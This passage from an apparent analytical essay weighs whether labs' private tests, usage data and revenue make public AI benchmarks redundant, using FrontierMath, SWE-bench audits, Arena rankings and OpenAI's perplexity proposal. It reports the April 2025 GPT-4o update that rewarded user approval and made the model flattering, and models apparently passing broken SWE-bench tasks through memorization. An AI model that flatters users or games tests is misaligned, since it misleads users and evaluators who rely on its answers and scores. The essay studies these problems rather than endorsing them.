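The best-known commissioned test is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark made by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch announced it in November 2024 without saying who had paid for it. OpenAI's role became public that December, around the time the company announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch explained in *Clarifying the creation and use of the FrontierMath benchmark* (2025) that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see all the problems and their solutions,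 except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside.

Supporters of the redundancy argument can reasonably cite this deal. OpenAI wanted a hard mathematics test and had the money to get one. If Epoch had refused, OpenAI could have hired mathematicians itself or gone to another supplier. So p in the earlier formula, the chance that the lab would have obtained an equivalent test, was high.

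But the same deal suggests that OpenAI's existing tests did not suffice. After years of training language models, the company still paid outsiders for 300 new problems. Hard problems also take months to write and check, so D, the delay before the lab would have had its own equivalent, was probably not close to zero. A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI already had good mathematics tests and wanted a result on one that carried another organization's name. In that case, the purchase is better evidence of the value of public scores than of gaps in OpenAI's private testing.

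FrontierMath also shows that a benchmark can be public for most developers and nearly private for another. OpenAI already had the math problems that were published, while its rivals learned that the test existed, what it covered and how well OpenAI had done. Epoch later tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on it, entering the problems by hand in the Gemini app because the model wasn't available any other way. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* also includes comments from two professional mathematicians whom Epoch paid to try the model. Google thus received a detailed outside assessment based partly on a benchmark that OpenAI had funded.

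### What benchmark builders say about industry practice

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks about how companies use them. Each interview lasted about an hour and took place between November 2025 and January 2026. The researchers then searched the transcripts for common themes. Four of the five interviewees worked in industry and one in academia. Their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language.

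The industry participants said their companies needed safety evaluations to make important decisions, but the evaluations they described did not include published benchmarks. They relied on red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and on user logs and feedback. One called this "a developing ecosystem which constantly adapts, adapts, adapts, adapts". By contrast, only one of the five regularly updated their own published benchmark. Some did not know whether anyone was using theirs.

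The study therefore directly supports the first premise in safety work, but its sample is very small. Li and colleagues found participants through their own professional networks and social media, and note that interviewees may want to appear competent. The paper doesn't name employers, so readers can't tell from it what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind do.

Its findings carry over only partly to tests of ability. Companies that build their own safety tests very probably build their own programming tests too, and the system cards show that the leading labs do. But the finding that practitioners ignore published benchmarks probably doesn't carry over. Programming scores are easier to interpret than safety scores, since experts often disagree about whether a reply is harmful, and one participant complained that nobody knew what a good or bad safety score meant. Labs also quote public ability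 scores in nearly every launch, and Lambert reports that they use some of the same benchmarks during development.

### Gaps, costs and overfitting

Private tests miss problems even when a lab has many of them. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude made its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) acknowledges that the company's evaluations failed to detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Since the tests mainly checked whether Claude eventually succeeded, they missed many of the earlier mistakes that had annoyed users.

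A test can also miss an improvement. Anthropic's guide to testing agents gives the example of Qodo, which makes code-review tools. Qodo was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 at first because its tests gave the model a single attempt at short tasks, while the model had improved most on long ones. Qodo then built new tests that showed the gains. Qodo is a customer rather than a lab, but a lab with outdated tests could discard a useful change for the same reason.

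Complaints about a released model are weaker evidence of a gap in the developer's private tests. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) reported such complaints a day after Gemini 4 came out with impressive scores. Google's private tests may have missed a problem, or Google may have known about it and released the model anyway.

Some abilities are hard to test because nobody has defined them well. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by researchers at Google, argues that without a clear way to measure general intelligence, it is difficult to judge how close AI is to having it. If Google, one of the richest labs, had already solved this problem privately, its researchers would have had less reason to propose a public framework. A developer can still make a lot of progress by improving specific skills that it can measure.

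Good hard tasks are difficult to produce even with plenty of money. The people best able to write them are often busy and expensive, and their answers still need checking. Lambert gives an example from Humanity's Last Exam, a public benchmark of expert questions, which asked what the rarest noble gas on Earth was in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an element of which scientists had made only a few atoms. It is probably a solid, probably reacts too readily to count as noble, and doesn't occur naturally. A private test can contain equally bad questions, and fewer outsiders are able to notice them.

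Developers can also overfit a private test, meaning that they tune a model to the test's quirks until the score overstates its ability. This can happen without cheating. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good versions of a model, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will on average be about 1.9 points too high. The team will pick that version and may believe it has made progress. If it repeats this every week with the same test, it can accumulate changes that raise the score but do little to improve the model.

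Developers usually guard against tuning to a test by keeping a second one that engineers never use to choose between versions. This works only if engineers leave the second test alone, which gets harder when a launch is close. An outside body can enforce the separation. In a pilot that Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August, outside evaluators tested a Gemini model without showing Google their questions or seeing the model's weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the evaluators as AVERI, an auditing organisation, and Singapore's AI safety institute. The evaluators ran their questions inside protected hardware, so neither side had to trust the other with its secrets. The lab gets a score that its staff could not have tuned for, but it has to rely on outsiders to produce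 that score.

Developers may have based the design of their private tests on public ones. OpenAI PRs, for example, has almost the same design as SWE-bench, which academic researchers published in 2023. OpenAI had used automatic checks to grade code since at least 2021, so it might have arrived at this design by itself. But if it borrowed the idea, OpenAI PRs isn't evidence that SWE-bench was redundant, because SWE-bench shaped it. A lab's current private tests can't show what it would have built without public benchmarks.

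### What outsiders cannot see

No leading lab publishes a full list of its private tests, and outsiders don't know which 50 or so have priority, how often the list changes or who can add to it. Lambert notes that labs also don't disclose which public benchmarks they try to improve on during development and which they save for a final check. Outsiders can't fully check what went into the training data either. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google lists broad categories such as web documents, code and images, and declines to give more detail for security reasons.

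Labs' system cards focus on abilities that could be dangerous, because the labs' safety policies require them to assess those. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares these disclosures across companies. Some are quite specific, such as a set of eight hacking challenges that cover four skills. Labs don't have a similar duty to explain how they test a model's spreadsheet skills or writing, although such tests may affect far more of their daily decisions.

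The abilities that nobody at a lab has thought to measure are the hardest for outsiders to see, because there is usually no record of them. Outsiders can learn about existing tests from system cards, and a public failure such as GPT-4o's flattery can reveal that a test was missing.

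## Users and revenue as guides to what developers build

The second premise of the redundancy argument is that demand favours the same abilities as public benchmarks. The leading labs have plenty of evidence about demand. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold the data on real-world use, and developers of open-weight models often see little of it because other people run their models. Demand clearly favours programming, but it does much less to explain why labs work on competition mathematics or abstract puzzles.

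### What developers can learn from their users

Usage logs record what people ask for. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) used software to sort conversations in Claude's chat app and in Cowork, an agent for office work, by what they produced. Explanations accounted for 17% of conversations, documents and reports for 15%, and guidance for 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. The logs also indicate how much computing each kind of work requires. Among work conversations, those about building apps used more than three times as many tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) as the median, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many.

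Developers can't learn from usage logs about tasks that people never try, and a request doesn't show whether the answer was good. Usage totals also change for reasons unrelated to the model. In Anthropic's February 2026 sample, coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai. The trade news site PPC Land explains that the share fell by 12 percentage points in countries where students were on holiday, but by only 5 points where they were in term. A Super Bowl advertisement had also brought in many casual users.

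Surveys can fill some of the gaps. When Anthropic asked users which tasks they thought AI would never be able to do, the most common answer was that it lacked the judgement and awareness of context their work required. An engineer would still have to turn that answer into something measurable.

Developers can also ask users to rate answers, or they can run an A/B test, giving different users different versions of a model and comparing their reactions. Large developers can make these comparisons precise. If 10,000 people each choose between two answers, the standard error is half a percentage point, compared with about 2.2 points for one run of a 500-task benchmark. But people rate what they like at the time, and someone who can't check an answer may approve of a wrong one.

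Large customers can be much more specific. More than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September 2026, and about 250 of them brought at least $10 million (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). A customer of that size can say exactly which task fails and supply examples, and it can also leave. Usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and many customers had made no long-term commitment. But customers mostly ask for improvements on tasks they already give the model or hope to give it soon.

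Revenue shows what people will pay for, but its causes are hard to separate. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which was slow growth by its standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests several reasons: people disliked some of the Claude models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and Anthropic's Fable model had problems over data retention. Some people also blamed the season. An engineer could not tell from the total which of these to work on.

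A better model can bring in less money at first. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, quotes Anthropic's claim that this model cut customers' cost per task by about 40% from the previous model's. Customers who pay by usage would have to run about two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic's revenue to stay the same. Some customers also pay for work that helps them very little. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%.

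### Coding

Coding is the strongest evidence for the second premise. Within six months of its public launch, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, reached $1 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year). By February 2026 that figure was above $2.5 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic's total annualised revenue was then $14 billion, so Claude Code brought in about 18% of it. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code the biggest driver of the company's growth.

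That 18% leaves out other companies' programming tools that run on Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that coding made up 35% of Claude use in February 2026, more than any other application, and that a growing share of it went through the interface that lets customers' software call the model directly. That same month, *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) estimated that Claude Code was writing 4% of public code changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. By contrast, Rijo reports that business users of Claude who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average.

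Coding looks far less important when measured by its share of ChatGPT messages. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes a 2025 study of 1.5 million consumer conversations, carried out with the Harvard economist David Deming. The technology site Gizmodo noted that only 4.2% of messages concerned programming, though a study of consumers misses much of the programming that companies pay for. Managers have to decide which measure to follow, because coding would still rank well down the list by number of messages but near the top by revenue.

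For coding, the labs also have their own staff's experience to guide them. Anthropic disclosed in its stock-market listing documents that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported the 90% figure in October. According to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, an amended version of the filing adds that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. This means that Anthropic's engineers depend on Claude for nearly everything they build, although 45 times as much code is not 45 times as much progress.

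An Anthropic engineer who watches Claude break a program learns about the weakness that day, has the code needed to reproduce it, and wants it fixed. Fixing it speeds up work on the next model. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that about 90% of Anthropic's research and development involves close collaboration with Claude. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic would hardly need an outside benchmark to learn that coding matters.

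Staff sometimes encounter a problem before customers do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so staff began building tools to keep track of it. A company with that problem has a reason to make its agents report more briefly and clearly, whether or not a public benchmark tests for this.

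Two things limit how much the coding case proves. First, a developer can know that coding matters without knowing what its model does badly. Second, Anthropic's engineers use particular languages and tools, so they may never encounter a fault that affects a bank with 40-year-old software.

The other limit is that the revenue came too late to show what guided the labs in 2023 and 2024. SWE-bench dates from 2023, but Anthropic released the first preview of Claude Code only in February 2025, and the revenue came later still. Some demand did exist earlier. In 2022, GitHub began selling Copilot, a tool that uses an OpenAI model to suggest code as a programmer types. Labs would very probably have improved their models' coding without SWE-bench, but they might have taken longer to focus on fixing bugs in whole projects, which Copilot's users were not yet asking it to do.

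### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how user signals can lead a developer to make a model worse. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each reply on several rewards, such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI says each change had looked helpful alone, but it believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

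An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.9 on the main reward and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval counts for 30% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.81 to 0.76. If it counts for 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.75. Two small increases in approval's weight could each be harmless alone but together put the flattering reply ahead.

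OpenAI's A/B test before the launch was poorly suited to catching the fault, because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had convinced it that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the old version.

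OpenAI had already discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But it added a test for flattery to its launch checks only after withdrawing the update. More thumbs-up data could not have replaced that test, because someone had to decide that an agreeable answer can be bad and write a test that scores it lower. OpenAI could do this privately, so the episode is evidence against relying on demand signals alone, but only weak evidence that developers need public benchmarks.

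### Competition mathematics and abstract puzzles

Few people ask a chatbot to solve olympiad problems. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that in the 2025 study of ChatGPT, practical guidance made up 28.3% of use, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%. By June 2025, 73% of use was unrelated to work. Claude users ask for help with mathematics, but Anthropic's June 2026 report describes these requests as typical of coursework. It also places calculations among the tasks that leave Claude the fewest decisions, whereas solving a hard competition problem requires finding an approach that nobody has suggested.

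Demand for homework help gives developers a reason to make a model reliable at school and university mathematics, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI commissioned 300 extremely hard problems for FrontierMath. Abstract puzzles are even further from anything people pay for. In the original ARC-AGI tasks, for example, the model is given a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

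Developers have other reasons to work on such problems, and easy grading is an important one. Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school pupils, is a whole number from 0 to 999. Software can grade any number of attempts by comparing each answer with the correct one, and a random guess has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. An ARC-AGI answer is similarly easy to check, because every square must match. Essays and personal advice have no answer key, so grading them risks rewarding flattery, as the GPT-4o update showed.

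Easy grading matters little to developers unless training on competition problems also improves the model's performance on other kinds of work. Developers hope for this effect, which is called transfer. A model that learns to check its steps and abandon a failing approach in mathematics might do the same when it analyses a company's accounts. A lab can test this by training two copies of a model, one with extra mathematics and one without, and comparing them on work that customers pay for. If the copy with extra mathematics does better, the lab has a commercial reason to teach competition mathematics even though no customer has asked for it. The hope of transfer can also influence a lab that hasn't run the test, even if the test would have found no transfer.

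Franzen describes Anthropic's longer-term ambition to run millions of copies of Claude on assignments lasting weeks, a "country of geniuses in a data center". A company with that goal will want strong reasoning whatever its current customers ask for. High scores on famous problems also bring publicity, which gives labs a reason to pursue them apart from customer demand.

The redundancy argument can therefore hold for mathematics even where the second premise fails, because a lab that wants checkable training problems doesn't need a public AI benchmark to find them. Mathematics competitions are much older than language models, and their organisers have published decades of problems with answers. Abstract puzzles are different because François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, created the ARC puzzles in 2019 specifically to test AI. Without them, labs might have trained reasoning on other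 puzzles, but they would have had little reason to choose ones with coloured grids.

### How far demand alone would have led developers

The table below orders abilities by how likely developers would have been to pursue them because of demand alone, from almost certain to unlikely. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence above, not a measurement.

| Ability | What developers learn from demand | Would demand alone have been enough? |
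|---|---|---|
| Programming | High revenue and constant use by the labs' own staff | Almost certainly |
| Explanations, writing and office documents | Very common requests, but lower spending per user | Very probably, with less money behind the work |
| Long office tasks carried out by agents | Few clear signals until products existed, then fast adoption | Probably, but later |
| Honest answers that users may dislike | Complaints after a bad release, but ratings can reward flattery | Only in part |
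| Competition mathematics | Many homework questions, few harder ones | Up to the level of coursework |
| Abstract puzzles | Almost nothing | Very unlikely |

Long office tasks are the hardest to classify. Anthropic released a preview of Cowork in January 2026, and Rijo reports that its adoption outpaced Claude Code's at the same stage. Demand evidently existed before the product did, but customers could not show it through their usage. Two years earlier, a developer that looked only at its logs would have seen requests for drafts and summaries, because that was what chatbots could do. Researchers can write a test for an ability long before anyone can sell it. A lab with ambitious plans can too, but it has to think of the test without help from its customers.

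## What a public benchmark adds to private tests

A developer that wants to improve an ability before customers ask for it needs a test, and outside researchers may already have published one. The third premise of the redundancy argument is that such a benchmark tells a developer little it would not learn anyway. SWE-bench is a good case for checking this premise because OpenAI adopted it despite having coding tests of its own. OpenAI repaired the benchmark, reported scores on it for a year and a half, and then explained why it was dropping it.

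### What OpenAI took from SWE-bench

In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench, which academic researchers had released the year before, as one of several tests of how well its models could do software work without supervision. It tested this skill because its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, treated it as a sign of how much a model could do on its own.

OpenAI found that a model could repair code correctly and still fail a task. In one task, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that a function ignored a setting called "copy". A repair passed only if it displayed a warning with the exact wording that the library's developers had chosen in a discussion the model could not see. OpenAI had three programmers review each of 1,699 tasks and rejected 68.3% of the tasks because of vague descriptions, unfair checks or other faults. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the 500 tasks that OpenAI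 kept, about twice its 16% on the original benchmark.

Outsiders therefore gave OpenAI a format and a large stock of candidate tasks, and SWE-bench's creators also helped with the new version. OpenAI still had to pay to make the measurement reliable. A company that can organise 5,097 reviews can also collect bug reports from public projects, so the benchmark probably saved OpenAI some months of work at most. So far, this fits the third premise.

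Anyone could download SWE-bench, so many outside teams competed to build better scaffolds for it, often around OpenAI's own models. A private test could not have produced this work. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. OpenAI concluded that it had to allow for such improvements when judging a model's risks and keep repeating its tests after training ended.

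In this case, OpenAI learned something new about its own model from a public benchmark. Its engineers might have built an equally good scaffold themselves, but few people had experience with agents at the time, and many teams trying different designs were likely to find a good one sooner than a single company would.

### How the benchmark wore out

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark. It selected 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers examine each one. OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. One task, from the code-checking tool Pylint, required a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the task description.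 Another described one bug in a SymPy function, but its tests covered three.

About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best result so far. A single run at that level has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so engineers at a leading lab had very little room to detect a real improvement.

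A model could get past that ceiling by reproducing memorized answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the task description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1. Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. That gain may have had other causes, but nobody could rule out memorization from the score alone.

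Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple theoretical model of this decline. They describe how well a single task separates the best AI models as:

Usefulness of a task = φ(difficulty − ability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ is highest when the task's difficulty matches the ability of the best models, and falls as the task becomes too easy or too hard for them. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the task has become, whether through leaks or developers' tuning. A task of the right difficulty with an exposure of 0.5 is worth half as much as the same task with an exposure of 0. Because models keep improving while the tasks stay the same, a fixed benchmark stops helping the leading labs first, but a developer whose model solves 40% of the tasks can still learn from it.

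OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer, more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks then reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the tasks broken and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. The company estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

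The top score of 80.3% means about 587 tasks solved. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some tasks had checks so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. On others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it.

OpenAI warns in the same audit that flawed evaluations can affect research priorities. This counts against the third premise, because faults in an outside benchmark could not have distorted OpenAI's plans if private tests and customers had already settled what it should work on. But the warning is about evaluations in general, including internal ones, and OpenAI gives no example of a project that SWE-bench misdirected. The warning is therefore evidence that scores can influence a lab's plans, but only weak evidence that SWE-bench scores did.

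After the first audit, OpenAI said it would keep investing in privately written tests, and cited GDPval. Having experts write new tasks costs more than collecting old bug reports, but the answers are much less likely to be in a model's training data. OpenAI also asked other companies and academics to write such tests, and after the second audit it again called for new outside benchmarks. These requests suggest that OpenAI has some use for outside tests, though it might want them only to display its results, not to learn from them.

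OpenAI may have wanted good targets most from outsiders. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) writes that "hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." He adds that raising a score is expensive, but developers know how to do that much better than they know how to create a meaningful benchmark for the best models. On this view, a public benchmark is most useful to a lab when it identifies something worth measuring that the lab has not yet measured well. SWE-bench did this in 2023 and 2024, when repairing whole projects was a new kind of test. By 2026, OpenAI was paying engineers to find the benchmark's faults, and the third premise had become much more plausible for coding.

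### Why rank needs a shared test

A lab may learn everything it needs to know about its own model from private tests and still be unable to prove that the model is better than a rival's. This is a problem for the fourth premise, that a public benchmark gives developers little extra motive.

Labs compare themselves with rivals in private. Anthropic, for example, scores OpenAI's models as well as its own on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number for each model. According to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the group behind the original index, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, but most of the models come from Epoch's public dataset. Anthropic's private comparison therefore depends partly on public results.

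Such a comparison can guide Anthropic's managers, but outsiders can't conclude much from it. Suppose one lab announces that its model beat a rival's 80% to 70% on a private test, and the rival announces that it won 75% to 65% on a test of its own. Both statements could be true, because each lab chose questions that suited its model. A customer who can't see the questions can't tell which model is better. A public benchmark gives both models the same tasks, and usually neither lab chose them.

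Esposito and Zhang treat a benchmark score as a public signal of something outsiders can't observe directly:

Score = true quality + bias + (noise / validity)

Bias here means anything that moves a score predictably away from a model's true quality, such as leaked questions or tuning to the test. Validity measures how well the benchmark still separates the best models. If validity halves, the random part of the score doubles.

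The formula also shows that a developer seeking a higher rank can either improve its model or tune it to the test. Suppose its model has a true quality of 70 and a rival's has 72. Leaving noise aside, the developer could take the lead by tuning the model to gain five points, for a score of 75, or by making the model three points better, for a score of 73. A developer that cares only about rank will choose whichever is easier, and on a well-known benchmark with public questions, that is often tuning.

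A benchmark can rank models incorrectly even when their scores are honest. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, point out that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that a chosen set of models had failed, which puts those models at a disadvantage against any model outside that set. Suppose two equally good models each solve half of all questions, and which questions one solves is unrelated to which the other solves. If the benchmark includes only questions that the first model failed, the first will score zero and the second will score 50%.

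Customers are the most obvious audience for a ranking. The Information quotes Silas Alberti, who works on evaluations at the coding-agent company Cognition, describing them as an important way to persuade customers that Cognition's products suit their needs better than competitors' do. This is direct evidence that test results help to sell AI. But a test of one customer's needs has to be close to that customer's own work, which a general leaderboard may not cover. A large customer can also try several models on its own tasks before signing a contract. Public rank probably matters more earlier, when the customer is deciding which models to try.

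Investors can also learn from public scores, though perhaps not which company to fund. The Sequoia partners quoted in *Measuring is not enough anymore* used METR's graph to argue for betting on AI agents in general. Their article is therefore better evidence that a public measurement can attract money to the whole field than that first place attracts money to one company. Both effects could lead labs to work faster, but only competition for first place gives a lab a reason to care about a small lead.

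A high ranking may also help a lab hire researchers. A researcher choosing between two labs can't see either one's private tests, and a lead on a hard public benchmark suggests that the leading lab has strong researchers and effective methods. Pay, access to computing power and what friends inside the labs say probably matter more. Researchers also move between companies, so the best-connected candidates may already know which lab is ahead.

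### What labs do to get a high score

Many developers have wanted to top the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. Users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a rating for each model. No lab can produce these ratings privately, because they depend on votes from the public and direct comparison with rivals' models.

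In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that the Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. These companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see how each one did and publish only the best result. Meta was the most extreme example they found. The Arena's operators replied that they welcomed test versions from any developer, and that a developer who chose to enter fewer was not being treated unfairly.

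The reply addresses whether every company had the same chance, but equal chances don't prevent companies from inflating their scores. As with private tests, the best of several results is partly luck. If a developer enters ten equally good versions and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of, say, 8 points, the highest will on average be about 12 points too high.

Private testing can also find real improvements. Suppose the ten versions truly differ, also with a standard deviation of 8 points. The winner's rating will then be about 17 points above the average, and about half of that lead will be real. Users will prefer this version, at least for the kinds of request people type into the Arena. The developer has used a public ranking to choose what to release, so the ranking has changed the product as well as the publicity. If the developer asks the Arena to collect fresh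 votes on the winner before it publishes a rating, most of the half due to chance will disappear.

Wohnig and colleagues note that these voting sites don't verify who is voting, which leaves them open to spam and automated votes. People may also vote for the more pleasing answer. The flattering version of GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's trials with users, so a developer that works hard to win public votes could also end up with a flattering model.

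Spending on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that involve completing coloured grids, is another sign that labs value a high public score. Wohnig and colleagues write that companies have reportedly spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get top results on benchmarks like this one. They name no company and don't say what the computing was for. Customer demand can't easily explain the expense, since almost no customer needs such puzzles solved.

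But this spending need not have changed what any company built. A developer can spend the money on training, or it can pay for a higher score by letting a finished model reason for longer or try each puzzle many times. The second approach leaves the model unchanged, though the result may still show that longer reasoning works, as OpenAI's ARC-AGI result did for many researchers. The sum is also small for a leading lab. Half a million dollars would be one two-thousandth of the $1 billion that Anthropic's leaders discussed spending on training environments in a year. A lab could easily pay that much for publicity without taking engineers away from other work.

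The general reply to evidence about rank is that developers may produce their scores after they have made the decisions that matter. A lab can finish a model, run it on dozens of public benchmarks and announce the results that look best. In that case, the benchmarks affect only the announcement. Epoch AI guards against this selection in its index by adding its own tests and results from independent leaderboards, which appear whether or not they make the developer look good. Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimise for certain benchmarks, causing the index to overestimate some models.

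The reply is convincing for any benchmark that a lab first runs in the week before a launch. It is much weaker for the tests that Lambert says labs work on throughout development, since some of those are public. A benchmark's influence therefore depends on when the lab starts using it. Checking a benchmark every week while choosing training data can change the model a lab ends up with, whether the lab wants to learn something or to rank first.

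### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a shared measurement for a new purpose. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform common safety standards. He suggested that labs commit to limits defined partly by perplexity, and not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

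Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Testers record the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next, and calculate:

Loss = average of −ln(p)

Perplexity = e^loss

If the model gave the right tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average loss would be about 1.39 and the perplexity 4. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

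Labs already measure perplexity privately during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss, the measure from which perplexity is calculated, an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Labs didn't need a public benchmark to start using it. Perplexity is therefore a very strong example for the argument that public benchmarks give developers no guidance beyond what private tests provide.

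Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the numbers would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes from them that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A rival could not have learned this from its own tests, and might use it to decide where to assign its researchers.

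On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and for each lab to have to show adequate safeguards before passing a limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that labs kept to it. They argued that cautious labs would fall behind without shared rules, and said that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost." OpenAI, a leading lab, was openly saying that its position relative to rivals matters to it.

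Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. He welcomed the publication and released Anthropic's own loss figures, but said that loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it misses reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The figures below, from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), compare the pretraining loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

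| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against training any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining as one problem with his proposal.

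According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, Kaplan also warned that labs could easily get around a limit by changing their training methods so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. His most relevant objection here is that if labs had to limit only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and it has found evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

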